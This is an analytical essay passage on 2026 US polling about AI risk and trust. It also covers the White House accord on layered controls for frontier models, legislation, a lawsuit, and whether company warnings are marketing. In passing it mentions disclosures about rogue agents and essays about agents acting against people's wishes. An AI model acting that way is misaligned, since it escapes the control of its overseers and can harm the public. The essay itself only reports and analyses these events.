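Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew found in February that 59% had little or no confidence in the companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The two results don't show a fall in trust, because Quinnipiac asked about leaders in general terms, while Pew asked specifically about companies' responsible development and use of AI. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for its question.

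The question about independent standards mentioned the main objection, slower development, and 86% still supported them. When Quinnipiac asked what American companies should do about the pace of AI, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. Voters already preferred slowing AI down by a wide margin in July 2023, so the preference predates the warnings.

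Amodei's essay was mostly about agents acting against people's wishes, but the public worried more about what people would do with AI. So the warnings may have drawn attention to AI's dangers without persuading most people that such agents were the worst of them.

### The same question in March and September

Quinnipiac asked in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, so the answers to this question can be compared directly. The April 2025 and March 2026 results come from its March report, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

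| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

For the March poll, interviewers telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults between 19 and 23 March. The margin of error was 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting, so the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of

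0.25 × (1.96/0.033)² ≈ 882

people. Assume that the September poll was equally precise. The standard error of the change from 55% to 53% is then

SE = √(0.55 × 0.45/882 + 0.53 × 0.47/882) ≈ 0.024

which gives a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The 2-point fall is well within it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the September sample. Even if Quinnipiac had interviewed every adult in the country that month, the uncertainty in the March figure alone would leave a margin of 3.3 points.

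The polls therefore show no detectable change, but the essay may still have had an effect. If half of all adults had heard about it, nearly one in ten of those people would have had to change their answer in the same direction to produce a shift of 4.7 points. A smaller effect would probably have gone unnoticed.

A larger change would have been just as hard to interpret. The six months between the polls also included the Mythos announcement, the disclosures about rogue agents, Coxon's resignation, Trump's response to the essay, and changes in people's jobs and electricity bills. Any of these could have moved opinion, and some could have offset others. The essay might have moved trust in both directions, by frightening some people and persuading others that the companies were at last being frank.

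The question is also not well suited to this purpose, because someone could read about an internet-wide botnet, believe it, and still expect AI to be helpful at work and at home. A survey experiment would be much more informative if it showed the essay to half of its respondents and then asked all of them about their trust in Anthropic and support for a slowdown.

The larger change came earlier. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Both increases came before Anthropic announced Mythos and before any company called for a slowdown. Worry about work is at least as plausible an explanation for the growing pessimism as company leaders' statements about catastrophe.

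### Trump's accord

President Trump rejected the case for a slowdown almost at once. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he brought industry leaders to the White House to sign an agreement on the risks that worried them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, takes its name from the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". (He signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

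1. Internal controls, including measures to keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others.

The accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which did not mention boards and let companies choose the outside experts who tested their models. But like those commitments, it creates no legal duties. None of the four layers specifies a test result that would stop a release, and the companies agreed only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

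Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

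The accord is the clearest case since 2023 of an American government accepting company promises in place of law. It is weaker evidence that the promises changed anyone's mind, because Trump had opposed new AI rules long before the companies signed. He could cite the accord when people asked what he was doing about the incidents.

Trump's tone softened somewhat. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against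 robust regulations* (2026).

### A bill, a lawsuit and a secret

Some politicians took the warnings more literally than the companies intended. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

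In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law built on five principles instead. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also pace progress at the frontier and set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. Those speed limits are fairly close to the narrower ban proposed by Casar, a left-wing congressman. Amodei also welcomed a hotline that the White House had agreed with China for reporting AI incidents, which was a small start on the third step of his plan.

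On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence, they cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

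The most recent announcement is harder for the public to evaluate. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse of their models, but they did not announce a pause.

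In this statement, which combines the old message with the new one, the companies say that they have found something dangerous and are handling it. They have a good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing them could help attackers, but the public then has to take both claims on trust. Three-quarters of Americans had just told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the people making these claims.

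### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics answered Amodei's September essay within hours. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it made a case for stopping open-source AI and would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Quartz had said, more mildly, that the January essay also read as a positioning statement.

The suspicion has two versions. One is that companies issue warnings to advertise their products, since calling a product dangerously powerful also implies that it is powerful. The other is that they want favourable rules. Safety rules could favour large companies that keep control of their models, because large companies can afford auditors and testing more easily than small ones, and developers who give their models away can't control what users do with them. Amodei gave the second version some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would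 give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to keep the leading companies, including Anthropic, ahead.

The companies' financial interests strengthen the suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its leaked prospectus described how it could reach a value above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is poor evidence either way, because companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI delayed its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but this may have been less of a sacrifice than it appears, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

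The companies reply that their warnings have hurt them more than helped them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had informed the public about risks and argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or trying to capture its regulators. In November he added that the company had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. The law that Heck called for would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which a company that only wanted publicity would have little need to request.

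Amodei also confirms part of the charge, since he believes that safety helps a company compete and wants it to. He described telling new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies, he wrote, almost always became more interested in the same practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. On this account, a good reputation for safety is supposed to bring rewards, so benefiting from one doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings are insincere.

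A better test is how much risk each statement carried and whether it proved accurate. Writing the essay carried little risk. Letting METR's staff into the building carries more, since they can publish things that Anthropic would prefer they didn't, and the lawsuit has made every past warning a legal liability. On accuracy, Epoch AI found that Mythos was an advance in one kind of hacking, and the incidents of the summer did happen. The forecast of an internet-wide botnet within 6 to 12 months remains a forecast. Coxon's warning is difficult to explain as company marketing, because it came from someone who was leaving.

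Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who has long criticised talk of extinction, argues that the warnings have damaged public trust in AI. Other industry leaders seem to share his concern about trust, though not his view of the cause. At the signing of the accord, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned".

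The timing in 2026 gives only weak support to Ng's idea that warnings lowered trust, because Quinnipiac's figures worsened before that year's loudest warnings and then stayed where they were. Ng could still be right, since concern rose sharply in 2023 when the first warnings appeared. Even if the warnings did lower trust, they may not have done any damage. People who trusted a company's tests to keep dangerous models contained had good reason to trust those tests less after that summer, whether or not its chief executive wrote an essay about the danger.
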